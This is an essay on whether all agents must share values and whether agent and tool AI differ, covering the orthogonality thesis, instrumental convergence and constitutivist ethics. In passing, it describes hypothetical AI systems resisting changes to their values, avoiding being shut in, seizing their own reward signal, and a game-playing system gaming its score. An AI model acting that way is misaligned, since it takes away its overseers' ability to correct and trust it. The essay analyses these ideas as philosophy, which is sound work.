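# Whether all agents must share certain values, and whether agents and tools are different kinds of AI system

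## What the two questions ask and the terms they need

Philosophers and AI researchers use the word "agent" for something that acts, such as a person, an animal, a company, a robot or, on some definitions, a thermostat. Two disputes depend on what the word covers. The first is whether there is any value that every possible agent must have, whatever its designers or ancestry gave it to want. The second concerns AI systems that carry out tasks in the world, often called agents, and those that report an answer for a person to use, often called tools. The question is whether these are two kinds of system or one kind with different connections to the outside.

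The word "every" makes the challenge hard to meet, because a single exception refutes a universal claim. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes such claims as "All minds m: X(m)" and points out that even among minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, there are roughly two to the power of a trillion possible exceptions. He adds that for any physical system that ends up agreeing with an argument, an engineer could in principle build a near copy with one extra part that switches the output to disagreement.

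But a claim can have many chances to fail and still be true. There are infinitely many triangles, and all of them have three sides, because having three sides is part of what makes something a triangle. A claim about all agents could be true in the same way if it followed from what an agent is. Someone defending such a claim could also say that Yudkowsky's altered copy is no longer an agent. So whether the claim holds depends heavily on how "agent" is defined.

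People who take up the challenge give four kinds of answer:

- **A final value that intelligence reveals.** A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake. The thought is that any mind that reasons well enough will see what is good and come to want it. Yudkowsky discusses the hope that every advanced AI must arrive at one great moral principle without anyone programming it in, and he rejects it, since whatever judges the principle is itself part of the machine that somebody built.
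- **A value built into acting.** A person who sits down to play chess has to aim at checkmate, at least for the length of the game. Perhaps anyone who acts at all has to aim at something in the same way, such as succeeding at what they are doing. Philosophers call this view constitutivism.
- **A requirement of consistency.** Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no best choice among the three drinks. On this answer every agent must avoid such circles. It's a rule about how wants fit together, so one can fairly ask whether it is a value at all.
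- **A means useful for any end.** An instrumental value is something an agent wants because it helps to obtain something else, as most people want money. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, a paper on AI systems whose values people want to update, gives a stranger example: keeping one's present values. An agent that lets others change what it wants will stop working towards what it wants now. Armstrong claims this for "most" value systems, which is short of all of them.

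### Systems and agents

In this report, a system is anything that turns inputs into outputs by some rule. The rule may have adjustable parameters. A thermostat has one, the temperature on the dial, and a large language model has billions, which are set during training.

The best-known definition of an agent adds little to this. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, count as an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, while software takes in keystrokes, files and network packets and acts by writing to a screen, a disk or a network. This is agency in the broad sense, in which a system takes in information about its surroundings and produces outputs that affect them. Russell and Norvig admit that even a pocket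 calculator could count as an agent that "chooses" to display 4 when someone types in 2 + 2, but they add that this description would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They mean the concept as "a tool for analyzing systems" and don't claim that it sorts the world into agents and everything else.

An agent in the strict sense chooses its outputs because of the results it expects from them. Russell and Norvig make much the same distinction later in the chapter, using an automated taxi. A reflex taxi brakes because it has a rule to brake when there are brake lights ahead. A goal-based taxi works out that the car in front is about to slow down, that hitting it would be bad, and that braking is the only way to avoid this. On a dry road the two may behave identically. When it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi can revise its estimate of how well the brakes work, which changes all the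 related behaviour. An engineer would have to rewrite many of the reflex taxi's rules to get the same result.

A thermostat is an agent in the broad sense, because it measures the temperature and switches a heater. It isn't one in the strict sense, because it makes no prediction about what the heater will do. If someone disconnected the heater, the thermostat would go on sending the same signal every cold night. A person is an agent in both senses, at least when she is thinking about what she is doing.

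A route planner is hard to classify under the strict definition. Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool, in a passage that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. The program scores routes by things like distance and likely traffic and shows the user the best one. Its choice of what to display depends on the predicted results of driving each route, which is enough to meet the definition if it is read a little loosely. A literal reading excludes the program, because the program doesn't predict the results of displaying one route rather than another, such as whether the driver will follow it.

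### Utility and expected utility

Economists and AI researchers often write down what an agent wants as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Since actions rarely have certain results, they then compare actions by expected utility. This is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

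EU(option) = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the option) × (utility of the outcome)

Suppose Ana is driving to the airport. The motorway has an 80% chance of getting her there early and a 20% chance of a jam that makes her miss the flight. The side roads are certain to get her there just in time. She assigns a utility of 10 to arriving early, 7 to arriving just in time, and 0 to missing the flight.

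- Motorway: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Side roads: 1 × 7 = 7

So she takes the motorway. Ben faces the same roads but hates waiting in airports, and gives "just in time" a 9. For him the side roads are worth 9 and the motorway 8, so he takes the side roads. Carl hopes to miss his flight. He gives that a 10 and the other outcomes 0, which makes the motorway worth 2 and the side roads 0, so he takes the motorway like Ana, but for the opposite reason. All three can use the formula equally well to get from their wants and beliefs to a choice, and it works for any wants that can be written as numbers.

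The example also introduces means that are useful for many ends. With a free and perfectly accurate traffic report, Ana could take the motorway when it's clear and the side roads when it isn't, which would raise her expected utility from 8 to 9.4. Ben's would rise from 9 to 9.8. Carl would gain nothing, because taking the motorway every time was already the best he could do. The information helps two of the three and harms none. Whether that is enough to call it a value all three share depends on how one reads the challenge.

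A program can act as if it values something without representing that value, which complicates the question of what it takes to have a utility function. Russell and Norvig describe a simple vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It cleans the square it's on if that square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. They claim that no other program has a higher expected score, given one point for each clean square at each moment, no penalty for moving, and squares that stay clean after cleaning. Yet the program contains no representation of the score. An observer can predict the machine's behaviour accurately by saying that it values clean floors, but that value exists only in the observer's description.

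### The word "agent" in AI research

Researchers have complained that "agent" is vague for about as long as the word has been popular. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces its use in AI to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues, which described an "actor" as an active agent that plays a role on cue according to a script. About twenty years later, Hewitt said at a workshop that the question "what is an agent?" was embarrassing for his field in the same way that "what is intelligence?" was embarrassing for AI as a whole.

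In their survey *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat his remark and worry that the term could become "noise". Under their weak notion of agency, an agent runs without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it, and takes the initiative to pursue its goals. Their stronger notion adds concepts people normally apply to humans, such as belief and intention. They mention rationality only in a further list of attributes that researchers sometimes discuss, which also includes mobility and truthfulness. Rationality is roughly the assumption that an agent acts to achieve its goals as far as its beliefs permit, so a system could be an agent in the weak sense and still pursue its goals badly.

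A year later Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten rival definitions, plus a mailing list's FAQ whose writers declined to give an authoritative one. They pointed out that every program counts as an agent on Russell and Norvig's wording if "environment" means whatever supplies the input and receives the output. Their own definition is stricter. An autonomous agent must be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, follow its own agenda, and act so as to affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails because it runs once and stops, and the payslips don't normally change what it reads next. A thermostat passes, which they accept with some embarrassment ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes"). They also say that a spell checker attached to a word processor is typically not an agent, but one that monitored the typing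 and corrected it on the fly might well be. The two spell checkers do the same job but differ in how they connect to the person typing.

Large language models made the confusion worse. Bent cites two papers from the same AI conference, both with "agents" in the title. In one, the agents are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other they learn by trial and error to play games like hide and seek. To clear up the confusion, Bent proposes minimum requirements for an agent. It must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep a record of the state of its surroundings from one interaction to the next. Basic chatbots don't meet these requirements, and neither does any model that handles each input with no memory of earlier ones.

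Software engineers may have settled on a definition of "agent" for their own purposes. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, had collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter before he concluded that builders of these systems now mostly mean a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". "Tools" here are pieces of software that the model can call, such as a web browser, not the kind of AI system that people contrast with an agent. This is a useful description of a language agent, a language model that carries out tasks step by step with memory and access to software. It doesn't help with thermostats or people, and Willison doesn't offer it for them. He also reports that the confusion continues outside engineering, where many business people use "agent" to mean a replacement for an employee.

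### How one question bears on the other

Under the broad definition, finding values that all agents must share looks hopeless, because calculators and thermostats are agents and it's hard to think of anything a calculator must want. One could invent wants for it. Wooldridge and Jennings quote Yoav Shoham's description of a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is coherent, but as Shoham says, it gains us nothing, because we already have a simpler account of how switches work. The broad definition also settles far too quickly whether agents and tools are different kinds of system. Almost every tool takes in information and produces output that affects its surroundings, so almost every tool is an agent.

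Adding conditions to the definition of an agent changes the answers to both questions. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) compare two short lists of conditions from the philosophical literature. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require an agent to interact with its environment, work without direct outside control, and learn from past interactions. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues require it to be distinct from its environment, be able to start interactions itself, and follow some goal or norm. A system could meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions without having any goals, in which case it would have no values to share. Every system that meets the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues has at least one goal, but no two of these systems need to have the same one.

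A stricter definition of an agent lets us say more about all agents, but fewer systems meet it. If we also require that an agent choose by expected results, accurate predictions are useful to a great many agents, but reflex machines no longer count as agents. Requiring consistent preferences as well lets us describe every remaining agent with a utility function, under suitable assumptions, but it probably excludes most people as they ordinarily behave.

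This makes it easy to cheat by writing "wants to survive" into the definition of an agent and then concluding that every agent wants to survive. An answer is interesting only if the definition picks out a class of systems we had some other reason to care about, such as people or machines capable enough to be dangerous, and if it takes some work to derive the shared value from that definition.

The question about values is whether there is some value that every agent has, whatever else it wants. Anyone answering it has to specify whether "agent" has the broad sense, the strict sense, or a still stricter one, and whether the value is final or instrumental. They should also specify whether the value is in the agent's workings or only in somebody's description of the agent.

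A tool AI works out and reports an answer or a plan and leaves acting on it to people. In 2012 someone on the forum LessWrong asked, in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, how to explain the difference without using either word. The questioner first thought that an agent has its own goals while a tool has goals that someone else gave it, but this distinction seemed to fail for machines, because a programmer supplies the goal in both cases. Several replies said that both systems form a plan, which the agent carries out and the tool reports. One added that if planning can be separated from what comes after it, a programmer could turn either system into the other by swapping "display the plan" and "execute the plan".

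More exactly, the second question is whether an agent AI and a tool AI, once described in full without using either word, differ in anything besides their inputs, outputs and parameter settings. Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, the complete table of which inputs lead to which outputs, from the agent program, the mechanism that produces those outputs. Quite different programs can produce the same table, as the two taxis do while the road stays dry. So someone who says that agents and tools are different in kind could mean that their tables differ, or that their programs differ even where the tables match.

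## Whether intelligence restricts what an agent can ultimately want

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after axes that meet at right angles on a graph, where a point can move along one without moving along the other. The thesis opposes the view that intelligence reveals what is worth wanting, which would mean that all sufficiently intelligent agents share at least one final value.

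Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He thinks a machine far more intelligent than any person could have a single final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as possible.

### Three claims with one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for three claims of different strength. The weakest is that, for more or less any final goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that has it. Bostrom's statement of the thesis makes only this claim. He adds in a footnote that even if we knew how to build the intelligent part of a machine, it might not be easy to give the machine a particular goal.

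A stronger claim is that a goal's strangeness doesn't make it any harder to pursue. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky edited with others, calls this the strong form. On this view, an agent that wants paperclips needn't be twisted, inefficient or bad at thinking about itself, and its only difficulty is working out how to make them. Some goals are impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but they would be just as impossible for someone pursuing them for money.

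The boldest claim is that the AI systems people actually build are likely to have goals with little or no relation to how intelligent they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend only the possibility of such agents and then proceed as if they had shown this stronger claim, which makes hostile AI look more likely than the argument supports. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more careful claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

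To refute a universal final value, the possibility claim is enough.

### The exceptions its defenders accept

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis but admits that "taken literally" it is false. He sets aside two kinds of goal.

One kind of goal refers to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants above all to be much less efficient might start out brilliant, but it won't stay that way, and it's hard to see how it became brilliant. The same problem arises if it wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient.

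The other kind is too complex for the agent that holds it. If it takes five planets' worth of material to write the goal down, or twenty years to check what the goal is, the agent will never get anything done. Bostrom makes a related exception for very simple minds, which may not have the memory for complex motives. In a discussion under *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, one participant thinks this sort of case kills the thesis "stone-dead", because an agent with too simple a picture of the world can't hold some goals. Such cases do refute the thesis as literally worded, but they only involve agents of low intelligence. Armstrong's corrected version is about highly intelligent agents, which he claims can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

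These exceptions all rule out certain goals for certain agents. None of them gives us a goal that every agent must have.

### Hume's gap between belief and desire

Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Gaining intelligence gives an agent better beliefs and more skill at using them.
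2. No belief produces a new final desire by itself.
3. So gaining intelligence doesn't by itself give an agent a new final desire.

If Ana learns that it's sunny outside, she'll go out only if she likes sunshine or wants something else that going out would get her.

Philosophers still argue about step 2, so Bostrom offers three ways to do without it. Even if some beliefs motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. An agent might also be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or it might be possible to build a mind that pursues a given goal but is so alien that it has nothing we'd recognise as beliefs or desires.

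Bostrom's appeal to overriding desires is enough for his purposes, since he wants to know what such machines would do. It is less useful for showing that intelligent agents need not share any final value. If every intelligent agent came to believe that cruelty is wrong, and this belief always produced a faint wish to avoid cruelty, then they would all share that wish, even those whose other desires overrode it. To deny that they share any final value, one needs Hume's own view or one of Bostrom's other two suggestions.

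### Armstrong's construction

Armstrong tries to show how one could build an intelligent agent with any goal. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that tries to maximize its reward. If we can measure whether the world matches some goal, we can define a signal that rewards the agent when it does. AIXI pursues that reward by the same method, whatever the goal is.

No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking it to design a smaller agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If AIXI could do this in the thought experiment, then the smaller agent is possible, even though AIXI itself is not.

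The argument has two gaps. First, Arbital notes that a computable relative of AIXI can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. If we rewarded it for making diamonds, seizing control of the signal would presumably satisfy it just as well. Second, the best real-world agent that AIXI could design for some goal might still be mediocre. Armstrong assumes that it would be highly intelligent, which is what he needs to prove.

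His argument from oracles is better. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Suppose we connect a superintelligent oracle, which accurately predicts the consequences of any course of action, to a machine of ordinary human intelligence that has some goal G. Before acting, the machine asks the oracle what each option would lead to, and picks the one that best serves G. Together they make a superintelligent agent with goal G. The machine might fail to think of the best options, but it could ask the oracle for those too.

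Anyone who rejects this has to say either that nobody could build such an oracle or that no human-level machine could have goal G. Armstrong thinks the range of human motives makes it hard to rule out many goals. He adds that money or threats lead people to take on an even wider range of goals, such as filing papers, walking dogs and bombing villages, and that a machine could have any of these as a final goal.

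He also argues that anyone who thinks intelligence restricts an agent's ultimate goals must accept that, for some goal G, a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to succeed would fail to design an efficient machine that pursues G. That's very hard to believe if G is making paperclips.

### Paperclips for pay

Arbital's main argument is simpler. Suppose aliens credibly offer us a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we make.

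1. We'd have no special intellectual trouble making lots of paperclips. We'd ask how many each plan would produce, and look for a plan that produces many.
2. These are factual questions, and their answers don't depend on why anyone is asking.
3. So a machine that asks them because it wants paperclips could be at least as good at making paperclips as we'd be if we wanted the money.

If this works, it supports the strong form, because the machine needs no ability that the paid humans lack.

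One might doubt step 3 because a machine that cares only about paperclips might never bother with electromagnetism. A woman who makes paperclips for money is still curious about other things, and perhaps that curiosity makes her good at physics. Arbital replies that if we can see how studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, the machine can too, and it will study electromagnetism for that reason. This reply relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means.

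Another objection is that such arguments prove too much. If there are enough possible minds that some want paperclips, then presumably some believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes that, to a sceptic, the number of possible minds supports only a very weak version of the thesis, since minds with odd properties might all be feeble. But the argument from pay doesn't carry over to arithmetic, because an agent that gets sums wrong will make bad predictions, and wanting something unusual doesn't stop an agent from predicting well.

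### Moral knowledge that motivates

Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths. It doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis by itself, because an agent could know those truths and not care. A realist who wants to reject the thesis needs to add that moral knowledge motivates. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sets out an argument of this kind, which he credits to Olle Häggström:

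1. There are objective moral truths.
2. We can know them, so a superintelligent agent would know them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligent agent would be motivated to act morally.

Philosophers call step 3 moral internalism. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The share who accept both is hard to infer from these figures, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

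His reply is about people who understand morality but don't care about it. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give good advice, but feel no pull to follow any of it. A strong internalist will say that she doesn't really judge anything to be wrong, because she uses the word without the motive that goes with it. But internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. A superintelligent machine could likewise tell us that killing is wrong and then kill us all to make paperclips. The internalist would be right that the machine had made no sincere moral judgement, but it would be just as dangerous.

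This reply challenges step 2. If a moral judgement has to include a motive, then assuming that a superintelligent agent would make moral judgements means assuming that it has the motive. A realist could insist that the professor lacks a piece of knowledge that any really intelligent mind would have. But then we should ask what else she does badly as a result. Arbital's imaginary paperclip maximiser can predict with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about right and wrong. If lacking this knowledge makes the maximiser no worse at predicting or planning, it is no less intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

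Dung reports that Peter Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethical considerations may have a common source. If so, an AI that learned to be generally intelligent would tend to become responsive to ethics as well. Dung answers that understanding morality is not the same as being motivated by it. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence is moral, so his suggestion is about which agents are likely.

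Dung's own evidence on likelihood comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as it can. Developers can train systems to do well on more or less any reward, including silly ones. For example, some game-playing systems have moved in circles indefinitely to collect points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of complex real-world skills from such varied rewards, and video games provide little evidence on that question.

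Müller and Cannon object to how the orthogonality thesis uses the word "intelligence". People can ask whether their goals are sensible, and a machine with general intelligence should be able to do the same. They argue that the thesis is false for the kind of intelligence that would make an AI dangerous. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the standard argument for AI risk still holds. Dung answers that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give an agent a reason to change it. For example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips would judge giving up that goal by how many paperclips would result, and by that standard it is nearly always a bad plan.

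But people do change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives like those for food and air, which we don't revise. But hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause, so people sometimes override even these drives. He also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect. That is possible, but if so, human examples can't settle the question for either side.

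An older essay, *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, tries to say what the moral truth is. It argues that good feelings are the only thing we directly experience as good, and that a superintelligent being would see that personal identity is an illusion. Such a being would have no grounds for preferring its own feelings to anyone else's, so it would want good feelings for everybody. A commenter objects that programmers already make software that has preferences about a model of its surroundings but has nothing like pleasure or pain. The essay's author grants that machines without feelings might reject moral realism. The essay also allows that people could force certain designs to behave unethically, which comes close to granting the possibility claim.

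### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Some philosophers think that certain wants are irrational even if they rest on no factual mistake. Derek Parfit, in an example Bostrom quotes, describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone, but when he plans ahead, he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day.

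If this is irrational, there may be things a perfectly rational mind couldn't want. Bostrom doesn't dispute that the man may be irrational, but says he needn't be unintelligent, since he could be excellent at predicting and planning. The thesis is about intelligence in that sense, and Bostrom chose the word partly to avoid arguments about what full rationality requires.

The reply works, but the example is complicated by a fault in how the man's wants fit together over time. On Monday he would pay to move his appointment from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to move it back. He can foresee this and still loses money both times, unless he finds a way to bind himself. We can remove this fault by imagining someone who doesn't care about Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. His wants are just as odd, but he doesn't pay to undo his own choices. So the example gives some support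 to the claim that an agent's wants must be consistent, but much less to the claim that it must want any particular thing.

### Goals that change with understanding

Jessica Taylor rejects both sides' assumption that an agent's goal is separate from its beliefs. Her "obliqueness thesis", as the 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* summarises it, is that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that are unaffected by it. Some of what we call values depends on an agent's concepts, language and limited reasoning, and changes as those improve. Goals and intelligence are therefore related, but this doesn't imply that all intelligent agents end up with the same goal.

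Suppose a machine's only final goal is to protect fish, and its builders thought of whales as fish. When it later learns that whales are mammals, it has to decide whether to go on protecting them. Its original goal doesn't settle this, because the goal relied on a category that lumped two kinds of animal together. Whatever the machine decides, learning biology has changed what it pursues.

This barely affects the possibility claim, because whether or not the machine keeps protecting whales, nothing pushes it towards human happiness or any other goal that all agents would share. It is a bigger problem for the strong form, because a person who protects fish for pay could ask her employer about the whales, but the machine has nobody to ask. According to Arbital, special difficulties in continuing to pursue some goals would count against the thesis. It is unclear how serious the difficulty is,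 and for many goals it may be slight.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raises a related doubt in the comments on the Arbital entry. He thinks it's plausible that only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems, such as goals about a system's own sensory data, because trainers may be unable to supervise anything else well enough. Yudkowsky proposes testing the thesis by asking whether a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had a stricter standard in mind, but says that even with a 50% threshold he'd only call the thesis "very likely", and that 99% confidence is far too high. He also thinks human values are more likely than paperclips to be among the goals that can't remain stable, so the thesis could be false in a way that makes AI more dangerous.

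Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence requires values. In any real situation, far too many things might matter for a computer to check them all. This is known as the frame problem. Evolution gave animals values that steer them towards what matters. He says language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, which lets them focus on what is relevant. A machine that tried to work everything out from a separate utility function would never finish.

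This is a good objection to machines that calculate everything from scratch, but a machine could learn from people what tends to matter in a situation without wanting what they want. A con artist, for example, knows what his victims care about and uses that knowledge for his own ends. Heylighen gives a reason to expect today's language models to reflect human values, but he doesn't show that every intelligent agent must share them.

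### The argument from selection pressure

The 2026 essay that summarises Taylor's view goes further than she does. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. What it disputes is that a self-improving AI would keep a narrow goal it happened to pick up in training. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, it argues roughly as follows:

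1. It takes effort to keep a narrow goal through every change in one's understanding. A paperclip maximiser has to keep translating between fundamental physics and an everyday idea of bent wire, and has to turn down changes to itself that would make it more adaptable.
2. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake avoids much of this effort.
3. Where agents compete and improve themselves, agents with lower costs tend to win.
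4. So the winners will tend to value intelligence for its own sake.

The essay doesn't estimate how large the burden in step 1 is, and it could be tiny. Remembering what a paperclip is seems easy compared with running a galaxy. Step 2 is also doubtful, because "intelligence" is an everyday idea too, and an agent that wanted more of it would have to keep deciding what counts as intelligence. A commenter questions whether more intelligent agents would win at all, noting that ants are very successful and that swarms of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete very clever ones.

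Step 3 depends on competition. An AI with a stupid goal might win once, early, and then prevent any rival from appearing. The essay calls this the real crux. It answers that even an AI without rivals would have to repair itself, control its descendants and guard against threats it can't fully foresee, all of which take intelligence. But that only shows that such an AI would need to stay intelligent, and it could do that while its ultimate goal was still to make paperclips.

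As evidence, the essay cites people, whose inherited drives for status and exploration have led to rockets and abstract mathematics. This suggests that goals can change a great deal as understanding grows, but not that they converge on intelligence, since thoughtful people have also chosen monastic life. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists findings that would count against its view, such as self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary inherited goals from drift, but reports no experiments of its own.

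Despite the title, most of this argument is about likelihood. The strong form is about whether a given goal would make an agent harder to build, and only step 1 is relevant to that. Even if every step is right, the conclusion applies only to the agents that win, and a newly built machine with no competitors might have none of these values.

### What is left of a universal final value

Only the argument from moral knowledge directly challenges the possibility claim. Railton's suggestion and the selection argument mainly concern which agents are likely. The argument from moral knowledge depends on realism, a strong form of internalism, and the assumption that intelligence guarantees sincere moral judgement. Taylor and Christiano give reasons to doubt strong internalism, and the assumption about intelligence is the least secure of the three.

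The orthogonality thesis could be false without all agents sharing a final value. Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligent machines people might design. Under what he calls incompleteness, there are large categories of goals that these machines couldn't have. Under convergence, they would all end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is enough to refute the thesis, but one agent could still want only paperclips while another wanted only to count sand, and the two would share no final value. Convergence would give all these machines a shared value only if every goal in the set had some part in common.

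These arguments are also mostly about very intelligent agents, but the original question was about all agents. A chess program that picks moves by looking ahead is an agent in the strict sense, at least within the game, and nobody thinks it has discovered moral truths. So intelligence very probably doesn't supply a final value that every agent shares. If there is such a value, it more probably comes from something that even the least intelligent agent does, such as choosing.

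## Whether acting at all commits an agent to certain values

A chess player can escape the rules of chess by quitting the game. Constitutivists think that acting also has its own standards, but that no agent can quit acting in the same way. If they're right, even an agent that wants only paperclips is bound by standards it didn't choose.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, splits the view into two claims, that we can derive the norms of rationality and morality from what it is to be an agent, and that we can't help being agents. Without the first claim, nothing moral follows from being an agent. If people could opt out of agency, its norms would bind only those with some reason to opt in, just as the rules of chess bind only people with a reason to play.

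The best-known versions of constitutivism come from three American philosophers, Alan Gewirth, Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, who disagree about what acting involves. The paperclip maximiser, here called the planner, is a hard case for testing all three. It cares about holding itself together and understanding itself only where that helps production, and it has no opinions about anyone's rights. The planner is an agent in the strict sense. A constitutivist has to say either that it's a defective agent or that it isn't an agent at all.

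### From purposes to rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept a moral principle or contradict themselves. He addresses the argument to the agent and tries to use only what the agent has already admitted, so it doesn't start from any moral belief. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, lists the main steps, following a summary by Deryck Beyleveld. Slightly simplified and renumbered, they are:

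1. I do something voluntarily for some purpose E.
2. So E is good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I need freedom and well-being in order to act for any purpose.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
5. So I have a right to my freedom and well-being, even if nobody else has such a right.
6. So other agents who act for purposes have a right to theirs.
7. So every such agent has this right.

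Gewirth concludes that agents must respect the freedom and well-being of the people their actions affect, as well as their own. He calls this the principle of generic consistency.

The early steps assume very little. If Ana is driving to the airport, she must think that catching her flight is worth doing, though she needn't think it's morally good. Freedom here means control over what she is doing now and the longer-term ability to control what she does. Someone who locks her in a cellar stops her from catching the flight and from doing almost anything else she might want.

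Critics mostly dispute the move from step 4 to step 5. A right, in the sense Gewirth needs, is a claim on other people. If Ana has a right to leave the cellar, others ought to let her out. But her needing something doesn't obviously imply that anyone ought to give it to her. A chess player may be able to win only if her opponent overlooks a threat, but she doesn't think he has a duty to overlook it.

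Gewirth would answer that winning a game is one purpose among many, while freedom is necessary for all of them. If Ana doesn't claim that others ought to leave her free, he would say, she has to accept that they may lock her up, which conflicts with her view that she must be free. The critic can reply that "may" only means that no rule forbids it. Ana can accept this and still fight as hard as she can to stay out of the cellar. This reply looks right, because wanting something very much is different from thinking that other people do wrong by taking it away.

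Kornai reports that Gewirth defends his conclusion against someone who denies that there are any rights, and against an amoralist who claims rights only for himself. The amoralist is in a weaker position because, if he says he has a right because he acts for purposes, he has to explain why the same reason doesn't give other people a right. Someone who denies all rights doesn't have to explain this, since he never claims a right for himself.

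The planner is such an agent. It needs to stay free to operate, so it will try to prevent anyone from locking it up. But it can regard being locked up the way it regards a flood in the factory, as bad for paperclips without anyone having been wronged. Gewirth would call the planner an irrational agent because it refuses to accept what its own purposes imply. If step 5 doesn't follow, though, the planner has made no mistake. Kornai raises another doubt, about step 1, because a loose coalition of AI systems might deny that any single "I" has the purpose.

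### Holding oneself together

Korsgaard argues in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that a person becomes a unified agent by acting. People have impulses that pull in different directions, such as hunger pulling them toward the fridge and tiredness toward bed. If the strongest impulse simply moved someone's legs, walking to the fridge would be something that happened in her, like a sneeze. For it to be her own action, she has to decide as a whole person, and Korsgaard thinks she can do this only by following a principle, such as "when I'm hungry and nothing more urgent is going on, I'll eat". A principle that applied only this once would be no different from giving in to the impulse.

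The principles that Korsgaard thinks acting commits an agent to come from Immanuel Kant. One is to take the necessary means to your ends. The other is to act only on principles that you could will as a law for everyone, and this second principle is supposed to commit agents to morality. The thesis *Kantian constitutivism and the limits of agency* calls her account ingenious but notes that it has critics inside and outside the Kantian tradition.

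The argument is weakest where it moves from a principle that covers all of my choices to one that could be a law for everyone. The planner can follow the principle "make a paperclip unless that would mean fewer paperclips in total", which covers every occasion and resolves every conflict between its plans. But it doesn't want everyone to follow a principle of the same kind, because other agents would use up its steel on things they wanted. Korsgaard defends the move by arguing that reasons are shareable by nature, so what counts as a reason for me must also count as one for you. The planner can compare its options without treating anything as a shareable reason, though, so she would still have to show that it isn't really choosing.

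Korsgaard would probably call the planner a defective agent. She needs this category because of a problem that Ferrero mentions for constitutivism in general. If meeting certain standards is part of being an agent, then someone who falls short of them seems not to be an agent at all, which leaves no agent to criticise. Korsgaard allows for better and worse unity, drawing on Plato's description of a tyrannical soul in which one obsession rules everything else.

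But the comparison doesn't fit the planner very well. The tyrant's soul is badly unified because the obsession has to suppress other desires. The planner has no other desires, so by the standard of unity alone it does better than most people.

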